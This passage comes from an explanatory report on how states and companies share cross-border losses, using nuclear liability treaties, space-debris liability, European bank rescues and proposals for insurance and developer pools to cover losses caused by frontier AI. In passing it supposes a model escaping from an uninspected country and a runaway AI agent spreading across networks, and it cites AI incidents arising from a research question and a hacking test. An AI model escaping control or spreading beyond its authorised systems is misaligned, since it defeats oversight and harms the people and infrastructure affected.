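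Reactor capacity also makes sense as the basis for an insurance premium. Sharing compensation creates no surplus, so a country will join only if it expects to receive roughly what it pays. A country with more reactors is more likely to have an accident, and most of the victims are likely to be its own residents. A formula based on capacity therefore charges each country roughly in line with its chance of drawing on the fund.

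The middle layer limits moral hazard. In the bank example, North stopped supervising properly once its neighbours shared the bill, and the remedy was to charge it more than its share of the benefit. Under the nuclear treaties, the French government pays €500 million before its neighbours pay anything, so it has a reason to keep inspecting its plants. The effect is weaker in Belgium and the Netherlands, where the law requires plant operators to cover €1.2 billion, so the government may have nothing to pay in that layer.

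Negotiators also had to avoid penalising countries that require operators to carry more security. Germany requires €2.5 billion. If the shared layer opened only after the operator's money had run out, Germany's neighbours would not pay for most German accidents, while Germany would still contribute to accidents elsewhere. So the members agreed to contribute as soon as compensation reaches €1.2 billion, even if the operator still has money left.

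### Working out one country's share worldwide

Under the IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1998), the state of origin must ensure that the first 300 million Special Drawing Rights (SDRs) are available, which it normally does by requiring its operators to insure. The SDR is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, and its value follows a basket of currencies. If the damage exceeds 300 million SDRs, all the members pay into a fund according to a formula in Article IV.

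Each member owes 300 SDRs for every megawatt of thermal power in its reactors. The members then owe a further 10% of the total that this produces, which they divide according to their United Nations assessment rates. A country's rate is the percentage of the UN's regular budget that it pays, and it largely reflects national income. If M is a country's capacity in megawatts, T is the capacity of all the members, r is the country's UN rate and R is the sum of the members' rates, the country owes:

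300 × M + (r ÷ R) × 10% × 300 × T

The US Energy Department worked out the American figure in a Federal Register notice, *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage Contingent Cost Allocation* (2014). It assumed six members (Argentina, Canada, Japan, Morocco, Romania and the United States) and an exchange rate of $1.54 to the SDR, which made 300 SDRs worth $462. The American UN rate was 22% and the six countries' rates totaled 36.62%, so the United States owed about 60% of the part divided according to UN rates.

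| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on American reactors | 307,000 MW × $462 | $141.8 million |
| Charge on all members' reactors | 450,000 MW × $462 | $207.9 million |
| Further 10%, divided by UN rates | 10% × $207.9 million | $20.8 million |
| American part of the further 10% | 60% × $20.8 million | $12.5 million |
| American total before the ceiling | $141.8 million + $12.5 million | $154.3 million |
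| Ceiling on the American share | 30% × ($207.9 million + $20.8 million) | $68.6 million |

The United States would pay the lower of the last two figures, $68.6 million. The ceiling is a country's UN rate plus 8 percentage points, multiplied by the total that all members would owe without a ceiling. The IAEA's guide to the formula, *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC)*, explains that without the ceiling, one or two countries with many reactors would have paid an excessive share in the early years, when there were few members.

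The other members do not cover the amount above the ceiling, so in this example the fund falls from $228.7 million to at most $143 million. The United States still provides about half of that. The ceiling does not apply to the state of origin, so the United States would owe the full $154.3 million after an accident on its own soil.

The ceiling rises as more countries with reactors join. It goes up by one percentage point when the members' capacity reaches 625,000 megawatts, and by another for every 75,000 megawatts after that. The department also calculated the American share if all 30 countries that had nuclear power in 2014 became members, with a combined capacity of a million megawatts. The United States would owe $154.8 million under the formula, which is less than its ceiling of $183 million (36% of $508.2 million), so the ceiling would no longer reduce its payment.

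Before Britain joined on 1 January 2026, the government told Parliament in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* that Britain would contribute about £6.6 million per accident, or 5.5% of a fund of about £120 million. Members set no money aside in advance and pay only if an accident exhausts the first 300 million SDRs.

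The two treaties treat countries without reactors very differently. The table below divides the same €300 million among three imaginary members. It assumes their UN rates are proportional to their GDP and leaves out the ceiling.

| Member | Share of GDP | Share of reactor capacity | Payment under the Brussels key | Payment under the worldwide key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many reactors | 40% | 70% | €178.5 million | €201.8 million |
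| Some reactors | 40% | 30% | €100.5 million | €92.7 million |
| No reactors | 20% | 0% | €21 million | €5.5 million |

Members have little room to dispute the figures that determine these shares. Each country files a list of its reactors with their thermal power, and the others have three months to object to an entry. Under the worldwide treaty, a reactor counts from the day workers first load fuel until they have permanently removed the fuel and stored it safely. A power station is also harder to hide than a failing bank's assets, which a finance ministry can move off the books. The UN rate and the GDP figure come from the year before the accident.

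### Fault, and victims abroad

Neither formula depends on fault. Under the worldwide treaty, though, the law of the state of origin can let governments recover their contributions from an operator whose fault caused the accident. The European treaty gives governments only the operator's own right to recover, which exists against a person who meant to cause the damage or where a contract provides for it. Under both treaties, victims can receive their money before anyone settles who was to blame. Similarly, the apartment owners in the first section could pay for the pipe according to floor area, then sue the neighbour who ignored the plumber.

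The worldwide treaty reserves half of its fund for damage outside the state of origin. Otherwise, claims from near the plant could use up the money before the neighbours received anything. Victims in any member country can claim from the other half. If a state guarantees at least 600 million SDRs of its own, without discriminating against foreign victims, the whole fund becomes available to victims at home and abroad. Countries that haven't joined get nothing from the fund, even if fallout reaches them.

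### Passing the American share on to suppliers

The formula determines what the United States government owes, but the government can decide who within the country pays. In 2007 Congress chose the companies that sell nuclear equipment and services abroad, and gave its reasons in the U.S. Code's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage contingent cost allocation*. Channelling protects an American valve maker from potentially unlimited claims after an accident at a foreign reactor, so Congress considered it fair for suppliers, rather than taxpayers, to pay for that protection. For an accident at an American reactor, the money would come from the existing domestic pool under the Price-Anderson Act.

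Suppliers would pay a retrospective premium, a sum that members of an industry pool owe only after an accident. Congress told the energy secretary to divide the bill by risk, based on factors that include the kind and quantity of goods each company supplied, the danger if those goods fail, the hazards of the plant that received them, and the quality of regulation in the plant's country. The secretary can leave out companies with tiny shares and goods with negligible risk. After a call for funds, a supplier would have 60 days to pay, or could spread the payment over five years with interest. A supplier that refused to pay would face a penalty of up to twice its premium.

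In December 2014, the Energy Department proposed two ways of doing this. Under one, officials would list specific goods and services and give each a weight of 2 if it was likely to lead to a damage claim, or 1 if it was less likely. Under the other, they would set the weights by industry sector. Both would exempt small suppliers and cap what any one company could owe.

As a simplified example, suppose the United States owes $68.6 million and only three companies have sold anything to foreign plants. One sold ten items of weight 2, another sold ten of weight 1, and the third sold five of weight 2, so they have 20, 10 and 10 points. The company with 20 points would pay $34.3 million and the others $17.15 million each.

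The rule is not in force. Congress set a deadline of December 2010, but by then the Department of Energy had only asked the industry for its views. The department's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage Contingent Cost Allocation* (2016) allowed more time for comments on what suppliers would have to report. The rule would have become Part 951 of the department's regulations, but a copy of those regulations stored on CustomsMobile in March 2026 goes from Part 950 to Part 955.

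The United States has belonged to the treaty since it took effect in 2015, so it would have to pay if another member called for funds. Without a rule, the department has no formula for billing suppliers, and Congress would probably have to find the money elsewhere. The states' formula uses only two figures for each country, its reactor capacity and its UN rate, while the suppliers' formula requires a record of who sold what to which plant and a judgement about how dangerous each item is. That difference may explain the delay, although officials also have little reason to hurry when nobody expects a bill soon.

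### Changing the formula

These treaties and their amendments have been slow to take effect. In February 2004, governments signed the protocol that set Europe's present sums and its 35/65 key, but it did not take effect until 1 January 2022. By then, almost 18 years of inflation had reduced the value of the €1.5 billion. The worldwide treaty, which needed at least five members with a combined capacity of 400,000 megawatts, took more than 17 years to come into force.

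A much smaller change is now under way. At present, a country without reactors is exempt from paying into the worldwide fund only if it is on the lowest UN rate. Four of the 12 members asked for a conference to exempt every country without reactors, and the conference adopted the amendment by consensus on 13 January 2026. Benin, the only member absent, is one of two countries that would benefit immediately, along with Montenegro. According to the British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation*, the change would reduce the fund by 3,756 SDRs, or about £4,000.

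The members want more countries to join and care little about the money those countries would contribute. When a country joins, its residents gain access to the fund but must bring their claims against the operator in the agreed court. British suppliers then no longer have to worry about being sued in that country. Even a small obligation to pay may put off a government that has no nuclear industry.

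Under the amendment, a country without reactors would apparently shrink the fund by joining. Under the present formula, its joining doesn't change the fund's size, because it pays part of the 10% that follows UN rates and the other members pay correspondingly less. The amendment would let it pay nothing, but its rate would still appear to count when the members divide that 10%. In the six-member example, a country with a UN rate of 2% would reduce the fund by about $1.1 million. The total loss could never exceed the part that follows UN rates, which is one-eleventh of the fund before the ceiling, so the members can afford it.

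All 12 members must ratify even this change, which the British government expects to happen quickly. Unanimity keeps all members on the same formula, but it also means one slow parliament can delay a £4,000 correction. A formula for AI losses would need a faster procedure, because the list of countries with the most capable AI systems could change several times in 17 years.

### Fukushima and the size of the funds

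No government appears to have called on either international fund. The European one has existed since 1974, and no accident at a member's plant has come close to using up the money that the operator and its own government must provide first. Neither fund covered nuclear power's two worst accidents. The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Brussels convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to victims in other countries. West Germany and Britain compensated their own farmers. Japan joined the worldwide treaty in 2015, four years after the Fukushima accident.

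The funds would have covered little of the cost of Fukushima. In December 2023 the Japanese government estimated the total at ¥23.4 trillion. About ¥8 trillion of that was for dismantling the plant, which the treaties do not cover, and ¥9.2 trillion was for compensation. The worldwide fund would have provided 117.9 million SDRs as of early 2026, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. At roughly ¥210 to the SDR, that is about ¥25 billion, or 0.3% of the compensation. The three European layers together, at €1.5 billion, would have covered about 3%.

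Japanese law makes a nuclear operator's liability unlimited but requires it to hold only ¥120 billion of financial security for a large reactor. After the Fukushima accident, the government set up a public body to give the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, the money to pay victims. The company and Japan's other nuclear operators are paying it back over decades. Japan had a clear rule about who was liable before the accident, but had to work out afterward how to finance the payments.

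Most of the damage was in Japan, and half of the worldwide fund, about 59 million SDRs, would be reserved for victims abroad, so the comparison is less unfavourable for them. That might be enough if an accident did most of its damage at home and contaminated only a little farmland across the border, but not if the wind carried most of the fallout into a neighbouring country.

The small sums may also explain why the members could agree on a formula. If the fund had to cover compensation on the scale of Fukushima and every share stayed the same, Britain's contribution would rise from £6.6 million to about £2.5 billion. With that much money at stake, governments might argue much harder about the ceiling, the weight given to reactor capacity and the exemption for countries without reactors.

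## The case for agreed criteria applied after the event

The nuclear formulas work because governments know, years before any accident, which reactors could cause one and how powerful each is. Nobody could have listed the sources of the 2026 AI incidents in advance, because the Medicare intrusion began with a research question and the one at Hugging Face with a hacking test. A treaty written in 2025 might have covered power grids, banks and weapons, but neither of these cases.

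The alternative is to agree only on the criteria and apply them once the facts are known. The International Law Commission faced the same difficulty with dangerous activities in general and decided not to list them, for reasons given in the commentary to its *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006). Any list would probably be incomplete and would soon need revising as technology changed. Outside a few fields such as nuclear power and space flight, the risk also depends mainly on how and where someone carries out the activity. This is also true of AI, since people can use the same model to draft a letter or attack a payments network.

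### Charging the careless country more

A formula also leaves out how the parties behaved. Suppose two countries have the same GDP and computing capacity, but only one inspects its AI developers. If a model escapes from the country with no inspections, a formula based on either measure charges both countries the same. A body that looks at the facts can charge more to the country that didn't inspect, which gives both a reason to do so.

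In the earlier bank example, North stopped supervising when a failure cost it only 4, and the remedy was to charge it 5.5 for every failure. Under agreed criteria, the body could instead charge North 5.5 if it had neglected supervision and 4 if it had not. North would then expect to pay 1.4 if it supervises (a 10% chance of paying 4, plus 1 for supervision) and 1.65 if it does not (a 30% chance of paying 5.5). It therefore keeps supervising, and it pays the higher share only if it has been careless.

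The argument depends on the body finding out what North did. North pays only 4 when its neglect goes unnoticed. With these numbers, the body has to catch neglect at least 45% of the time, or North does better by saving its money. That could be difficult for AI incidents, whose causes are often hard to trace.

### Leaving room to adjust

*Coordinating Bank Failure Costs and Financial Stability* (van Lelyveld and Spaltro, 2011) describes a distinction Nguyen drew in 2008 between two ways for countries to share the cost of a failing bank. Under a burden-sharing principle, countries commit to sharing the cost but settle the shares later, while under a burden-sharing rule they fix the basis for the shares beforehand. Nguyen concluded that the rule is better if an independent authority can enforce the best way of dealing with the bank, and that the principle may be better if no one can.

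This is probably because a country that dislikes its fixed share can block the whole rescue. North did this when the formula based shares on the size of each economy. If the shares had not been fixed, East and South could have offered North a smaller one. No authority can order governments to contain an AI incident, so Nguyen's argument supports using the principle for AI.

In 1999 the Italian central banker Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa called it "self-contradictory" to manage crises by rules, because emergencies always contain something unpredictable. His objection applies more strongly to rules about what to do than to rules about who pays. Governments could agree in advance to split the cost by GDP and still decide freely how to stop a runaway AI agent.

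### The 2006 draft principles

The commission's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (Centre for International Law, 2006) are mostly about getting money to victims. Under the principles, each state should make the operator of a hazardous activity strictly liable and require it to hold insurance or other financial security. In appropriate cases, the state should also require an industry-wide fund. If this would not be enough to compensate victims, the state of origin should ensure that more money is available.

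In the hypothetical $2 billion AI incident, the state of origin should therefore find the $1 billion that the developer and the industry pool cannot cover. The principles contain no formula for dividing that sum among several states, and no list of factors to consider. The International Law Commission wrote that it was unnecessary "to predetermine the share for the different actors" because the principles were general and meant to fill gaps. It left the shares to treaties on particular activities, which it encouraged states to conclude.

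The commission also had trouble agreeing on what the state of origin should owe. Pemmaraju (2023), who led its work on the subject from 1997 to 2006, recounts the dispute in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. One of his predecessors, Julio Barbosa, at first proposed making states strictly liable, but critics objected that the activities were lawful. By 1996 Barbosa's proposal made the operator strictly liable and the state responsible only for breaching its own duty of care.

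Developing countries also objected to answering for plants that foreign companies controlled and that their own officials might not understand. The example everyone had in mind was the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, from a chemical plant controlled by an American company. Data centres raise a similar problem. If a model running at OpenAI's planned site outside Sydney damaged a hospital's systems in New Zealand, Australia could count as the state of origin because the activity took place on its territory, even though the people who understood the model might all be in California.

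The principles fit AI poorly in other ways. They are not binding, and they cover only activities that risk significant harm through their "physical consequences", so they might cover a model that made a chemical plant explode but would not cover one that copied passwords. They also define the operator as whoever is in command or control of the activity when the incident happens. OpenAI was plainly the operator of its own tests, but if a customer downloads a model and runs it, the operator is probably the customer, who may have far less money than the developer.

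### Fault, or equal shares, in space

Governments have agreed on a criterion for dividing the cost of some space accidents between states. The United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971) makes a launching state liable without fault for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. For damage to another state's spacecraft in orbit, the launching state is liable only if it was at fault. If the spacecraft of two states collide and the debris harms a third state, the two are jointly liable and must divide the compensation according to their degree of fault. If the extent of their fault cannot be established, they pay equal shares.

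Suppose satellites belonging to states A and B collide, and the debris does $90 million of damage in state C. C can collect the whole $90 million from A. A is then entitled to $30 million from B if A was two-thirds to blame, or $45 million if the facts remain unclear.

States that launch a space object together can agree, even beforehand, how to split the compensation among themselves. A state that only provides the launch site counts as a participant, so it can face a claim for the full amount.

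Under the convention, the injured state presents its claim through diplomats, normally within a year. If another year of talks does not settle it, either side can demand a three-member claims commission. Each side appoints one member and they choose the chair together, or ask the UN Secretary-General to choose if they cannot agree. The commission decides whether compensation is due and how much, according to international law and "the principles of justice and equity". Its award is binding only if both sides have agreed to that; otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. The convention does not specify whether the same commission would settle a dispute between A and B about their shares.

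The convention also leaves "fault" undefined. Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, points out that it sets no standard of care for judging a state's conduct. Li expects AI to make this worse, because a state could argue that it breached no standard when a spacecraft acted autonomously. If two states both made that argument successfully after a collision, the equal split would probably apply, and fault would not affect how the loss was divided. Li proposes writing standards of care for AI systems into the treaty.

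According to *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* (Perry, 2025), the negotiators worried mostly about the simpler case of pieces of foreign government spacecraft falling on their own territory, and the liability rules have barely changed since.

### What Canada recovered for Cosmos 954

An accident of that kind produced the only formal claim any state had made under the convention by November 2024. On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The Soviet government had given no warning. Canada asked urgent questions about the reactor that day and received its first substantial answers in March. Its armed forces and atomic energy board searched for debris until October and found some fragments radioactive enough to kill.

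The costs appear in the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981).

| Stage | Canada spent (C$ million) | Canada claimed (C$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| January to April 1978 | 12.05 | 4.41 |
| April to October 1978 | 1.92 | 1.63 |
| Total | 13.97 | 6.04 |

The Soviet Union paid C$3 million, which was half of the claim and 21% of what Canada had spent. Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, explain that Canada claimed only its extra costs, leaving out staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway. It also left out interest and the help the United States had provided at an estimated cost of $3 million. The talks took three sessions in 1980. By the time of the settlement in April 1981, which did not expressly acknowledge liability, Canada had waited more than three years for the money.

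Li views the case favourably. Because the Soviet Union was liable without fault, the two governments could skip the question of blame and negotiate only the amount. Li also suggests that the claim could be a precedent for recovering the cost of containing a danger even when nobody has suffered direct damage. That would matter for AI, since Australia's costs after the Medicare breach were mostly for investigation and repair.

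But Cosmos 954 was about as easy as these cases get. The only launching state admitted that the satellite was its own, so governments didn't have to divide the bill between them. The claims commission never met. In more than 50 years, no formal claim has tested the rule on fault and equal shares.

### Criteria for bank rescues

When the 2008 crisis arrived, European governments had a short list of criteria for sharing the cost of bank rescues. Under the European Union's *Memorandum of Understanding on Cooperation between the Financial Supervisory Authorities, Central Banks* (2008), which took effect on 1 June that year, if governments spent public money on a cross-border bank, they would share the net cost "on the basis of equitable and balanced criteria". These criteria would take into account the economic impact in each country and the division of supervisory powers between home and host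 countries.

The memorandum did not specify how to weight these two factors or who would apply them. The finance ministry of the bank's home country would coordinate the talks. The signatories also agreed that they could not set the circumstances or timing of a rescue in advance, and that the memorandum was not legally binding.

The eight Nordic and Baltic countries repeated the criteria in 2010, and the Central Bank of Iceland described their authorities as the first to implement the memorandum. Their *Cooperation agreement on cross-border financial stability, crisis management and resolution* corrected the formula's starting shares for other factors besides bad assets and early warnings. A country would pay more if the bank was especially important to its financial system. It would pay less if it had prepared better for crises, had worked to keep the trouble from crossing borders, or would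 suffer exceptional damage to its public finances.

A joint group was supposed to calculate the starting shares before a crisis and record which corrections applied, so that ministers would not have to start from nothing. But the annex does not specify the size of any correction, and the ministers could disregard the group's result.

The countries also agreed to share only the cost of measures they had taken jointly, unless they decided otherwise. This stops a government from spending freely at its neighbours' expense. In a fast-moving AI incident, however, the rule would favour delay, because the first government to shut down infected servers might have to pay alone, while governments that waited to agree on joint measures could share their costs.

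### Fortis and Dexia

The main objection to agreed criteria is that they only postpone the dispute. Governments can all accept "equitable and balanced" criteria because each expects to interpret them in its own favour. Two banks tested the European memorandum when it was less than four months old.

Fortis was a Belgian-Dutch bank with a large business in Luxembourg, and it had overstretched itself in 2007 by buying part of ABN Amro. On 28 September 2008 the three governments agreed to provide €11.2 billion: €4.7 billion from Belgium, €4 billion from the Netherlands and €2.5 billion from Luxembourg. Each government would put its money into the Fortis company in its own country. The bank kept losing funds, and within a week the joint rescue had become a break-up along national borders. On 3 October the Dutch government bought the Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion. Belgium took over the rest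 of the bank and agreed to sell most of it to the French bank BNP Paribas.

Dexia, a French-Belgian bank that lent mainly to local governments, was not broken up. On 30 September Belgian and French public bodies and shareholders put in €3 billion from each country, and Luxembourg added about €0.4 billion. On 9 October the three governments guaranteed the bank's new borrowing. Belgium took 60.5% of the risk, France 36.5% and Luxembourg 3%, in line with the shares that investors and public authorities in each country held in the bank. Ownership was not one of the memorandum's two criteria. After Dexia failed again in 2011, the governments bargained over a new guarantee, cutting Belgium's share to 51.4% and raising France's to 45.6%.

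So the agreed criteria do not seem to have determined how the burden was shared in either rescue, and van Lelyveld and Spaltro conclude that the two cases showed the need for a more structural solution. They also mention that a 2009 European report, by a group led by the French central banker Jacques de Larosière, recommended adding more specific burden-sharing measures to the memorandum.

All three governments paid within days, so the episode does not prove that bargaining always fails, and the complete breakdown that Freixas's model allows for did not happen. Nor does it prove that criteria are useless, because the memorandum had no tribunal, deadline, provisional payments or share that applied if talks failed. Supporters of criteria can argue that an AI agreement should include some or all of these.

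### A tribunal with a deadline

A tribunal whose decisions are binding would at least settle the dispute. In 1935 the United States and Canada signed a treaty to have a tribunal decide a dispute over a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes had damaged crops and forests in Washington State. Schwartz and Berlin quote the treaty's instruction that the tribunal consider the governments' wish for a solution "just to all parties concerned". The tribunal awarded the United States $78,000, and in 1941 it set limits on the smelter's future emissions. But the two governments were on good terms and already knew what the damage was when they accepted the tribunal. Accepting one in advance, for losses of unknown size, is a much larger commitment.

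Even a binding tribunal would not make the shares predictable, because two tribunals could read "fault" differently. Courts usually solve this by building up decisions, but space law has had only one claim. AI incidents may be more frequent, in which case a tribunal could soon have enough decisions for governments to estimate their shares, though the outcomes of early cases would still be hard to predict.

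A deadline can prompt the parties to negotiate. Canada presented its claim for Cosmos 954 in early 1979, and talks began in February 1980, around the time Canada could have demanded a claims commission. The timing may be a coincidence, but a government that has been ignoring a claim has a reason to start talking when a commission is about to take over.

The convention's deadlines are very long for an emergency, though. After the claimant submits its documents, talks can take 12 months, choosing a chair another six, and the commission's work 12 more. That makes 30 months, and the commission can extend its own time. This delay may be tolerable for compensation if the victims have other money to live on, but it is too long for deciding who pays to stop an AI agent that is spreading from one network to another.

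### Paying first and settling later

Governments could solve the timing problem by paying provisional shares at once and correcting them when the facts are known. In the earlier containment example, each of the six countries could first pay $50 million towards the $300 million cost. Suppose a tribunal later decides that the state of origin should bear half the cost. That state would owe $150 million, so it would pay another $100 million, and each of the other five would get $20 million back.

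The state of origin would then have paid exactly the $150 million that the operation saved it. If the tribunal could charge it $200 million, the state would have been better off staying out, and a government that foresaw this might refuse to sign. An agreement therefore needs a cap on final shares, unless the state of origin accepts that it owes something for having let the incident happen.

The rules also need to provide for interest. At 5% a year, putting off a payment of $100 million for two years is worth about $10 million to the government that owes it, so a country expecting a large bill has a reason to drag out the proceedings. In the Cosmos 954 claim, Canada reserved the right to interest only from the date of an award by a claims commission, so delay before an award added no interest to what the Soviet Union owed.

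The Space Liability Convention has no interim payments, even though its preamble promises prompt compensation. Joint liability partly makes up for this. State C can collect its whole loss from state A without having to wait for A and B to settle their dispute about fault. This answers the objection well for victims, because postponing a dispute among the payers does them little harm once someone has paid. It is less attractive to A, which has to pay B's share and then try to recover it.

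### A share that applies if talks fail

A default share applies when the parties cannot agree or the evidence is insufficient. The equal split in the Space Liability Convention is simple, but it can reward a state for withholding evidence. In the example of the colliding satellites, state A owes $60 million if investigators can show that it was two-thirds to blame but only $45 million if they cannot, so it can save $15 million by withholding its flight data.

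The temptation to withhold evidence would be stronger with AI, because the developer and its government are likely to hold most of the logs. Under the 2006 draft principles, states should guarantee access to information that claimants need, but there is no penalty for refusing. A better default would be to count withheld evidence against the party withholding it, much as European courts may soon presume that a product was defective if its maker refuses to disclose documents.

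Equal shares would also make little sense among fifty countries of very different sizes. The Nordic and Baltic approach, which starts from a formula, is more suitable if the agreement limits the corrections. Suppose the formula gives the home country 80% of a €1 billion bill and a neighbour 20%, and corrections for fault can move the shares by no more than 10 percentage points. The home country will then pay between €700 million and €900 million. The two countries can dispute only where in that range the amount should fall, and if talks fail, the 80/20 split stands.

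This is the most convincing remedy for postponement, but it turns most of the arrangement into a fixed formula. Narrower corrections leave less room for the shares to reflect responsibility. In the bank example, a careless North paid 5.5 instead of 4, a correction of 15 percentage points on a bill of 10. If corrections were limited to 10 points, a careless North would pay 5, and the body would have to detect neglect two-thirds of the time, instead of 45%, to keep North supervising.

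## The case for making AI firms pay first

Fixed formulas and agreed criteria both make governments share a bill that a company ran up. Many lawyers and researchers think the company should pay it. The developer trained the model, decided how to test it and when to release it, and would have kept the profit if nothing had gone wrong. If governments split the loss by GDP, taxpayers in countries with no AI industry subsidise the countries that have one. If the developer is charged, it passes the cost on in its prices, so the customers who benefit from the product pay for the risk.

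Developers can also usually prevent an accident more cheaply than anyone else, according to the research that Trout reviews in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Customers can do less to prevent harm as models act more independently and developers come to know far more about the models than customers do.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compares frontier AI development to blasting and storing explosives, which stay dangerous however careful a company is. It adds that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's lab, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses. OpenAI's standard terms, for example, limit what the company owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, except for copyright claims, according to *The Insurance Industry’s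 Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. A customer who paid $50,000 in that period and lost $5 million could recover at most 1% of the loss.

### When the loss is bigger than the company

Liability influences a developer only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer has $20 billion, and one of its models has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. A safety measure costing $300 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%.

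The measure prevents an average of $500 million in losses a year (0.5% of $100 billion), so it is worth buying. But the developer can lose only $20 billion, so the measure saves the developer only $100 million a year, which is less than it costs. Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the developer more likely to have to pay without increasing the amount it can pay.

In 1990 the economist Randolph Beard pointed out an effect in the other direction. A company that may go bankrupt buys safety partly with money it would otherwise lose to victims, so safety costs it slightly less. In this example the discount is about $1.5 million, far too little to change the decision.

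If the law makes the developer insure the whole $100 billion, an insurer that only breaks even charges $1 billion a year without the safety measure and $500 million with it, so the developer buys the measure. This works only if the insurer can check that the measure is in place. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the developer loses even the $100 million incentive it had before, because the insurer now pays for the whole loss.

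Sharing losses among competitors can help or hurt too. If four richer competitors must split the $80 billion the developer cannot pay, the measure also saves each of them $100 million a year, so all five companies gain if each contributes $60 million. Each is tempted to let the others pay, as governments are in a bank rescue, although five companies that deal with each other constantly may find it easier to agree. But if the competitors must start paying as soon as the developer has paid $5 billion, the measure saves the developer only $25 million a year, giving it even less reason to be careful.

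### How American nuclear companies share an accident

The United States has pooled losses in this way for decades under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers accidents at nuclear power plants. Plant owners buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If the damage exceeds that amount, the owners of all large reactors must pay a retrospective premium. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum premium at about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion for the 95 reactors it counts. The commission's total for insurance and premiums together is more than $16 billion, probably because it includes a 5% surcharge that the Act allows.

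If an accident causes $8 billion of damage, the insurers pay the first $500 million. The owners divide the remaining $7.5 billion equally among the 95 reactors, at about $79 million each, so a company with ten reactors pays about $790 million. The company that had the accident pays the same amount per reactor as everyone else, so nobody has to decide who was careless.

The Act also limits what the government can collect to roughly $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the $79 million would take more than three years. The companies owe nothing beyond that maximum, and Congress has promised to do what it thinks necessary for the remaining victims. No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how smoothly the companies would pay.

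Although the division among companies is simple, victims may still have to fight over whether anyone is liable. The Act makes operators give up most defences only if the regulator declares the accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". In other cases courts apply state accident law, and they disagree about what it requires. Companies that followed federal safety rules have a defence in three federal appeals circuits but may still be liable in a fourth. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to settle the question, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026).

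Equal premiums give each company a reason to watch the others. The owners' mutual, an insurer that belongs to its policyholders, requires its members to join an industry institute that inspects plants. Trout describes a case in which a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer ignored the institute's warnings. The institute shared those warnings with the board and the regulator, which led to both executives' dismissal. But the regulator can also close an unsafe plant, so it is hard to know how much of the industry's discipline comes from sharing costs.

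An AI pool would need a unit other than the reactor for dividing contributions among firms. CSIS points out that the nuclear system covers about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. CSIS still prefers Price-Anderson to the alternatives as a template for an American AI scheme. It cites an industry proposal for about $500 million of private insurance, followed by a developers' pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

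### One liable developer, with compulsory insurance

Trout adapts the nuclear system more directly. He would make frontier developers liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers would define these by factors such as the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, or damage to critical infrastructure. The liability would be strict, and it would be exclusive, or channelled.

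Victims would claim from the developer, and its compulsory insurance would pay up to a legal limit. Trout suggests that a limit far above about $200 billion would do little to make developers more careful and would mainly lead them to scale back their activity. Bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, so if the legal limit is well above what a developer owns and the developer must insure up to it, victims have access to more money than they would under unlimited liability.

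Trout's other reason for compulsory insurance is that the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, because overconfident companies get ahead while cautious ones slow down. Compulsory insurance would make an overconfident company pay a premium now for the risk of a disaster it doesn't expect.

Under this design, one company is liable whether or not it was at fault, so losses are not divided among developers after an accident. The others contribute only through the premiums they have already paid, which insurers set according to how risky they think each developer is. Insurers would probably have to pool their money to offer so much cover, and Trout would also allow developers to form a mutual insurer.

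The definition of a critical occurrence would decide whether a victim has an easy claim or an ordinary one. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that insurers and policyholders may dispute what counts as an AI incident. The Hugging Face breach caused no catastrophe, but a court might have had to decide whether it could easily have caused one.

Exclusive liability could also make customers careless, since victims cannot sue a business that switched off a model's safeguards. The effect is smaller if the developer can recover its costs from that business afterwards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, says this is usually possible because exclusive liability rules typically govern only whom victims may sue.

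### Competitors who pay what the developer cannot

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would rely on other developers instead of insurers. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe it could not fully pay for, all the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Friedman, a law student when he published the proposal, took the idea from the state funds through which American insurers pay a failed insurer's customers.

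Each competitor would pay according to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from inputs such as computing power, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in its models and its revenue from AI. Suppose a developer causes a $30 billion loss, pays $10 billion and goes bankrupt. If the formula gives equal weight to computing power and revenue, three competitors might divide the remaining $20 billion like this:

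| Competitor | Share of computing power | Share of AI revenue | Average | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 40% | 45% | $9 billion |
| Second | 30% | 40% | 35% | $7 billion |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 20% | $4 billion |

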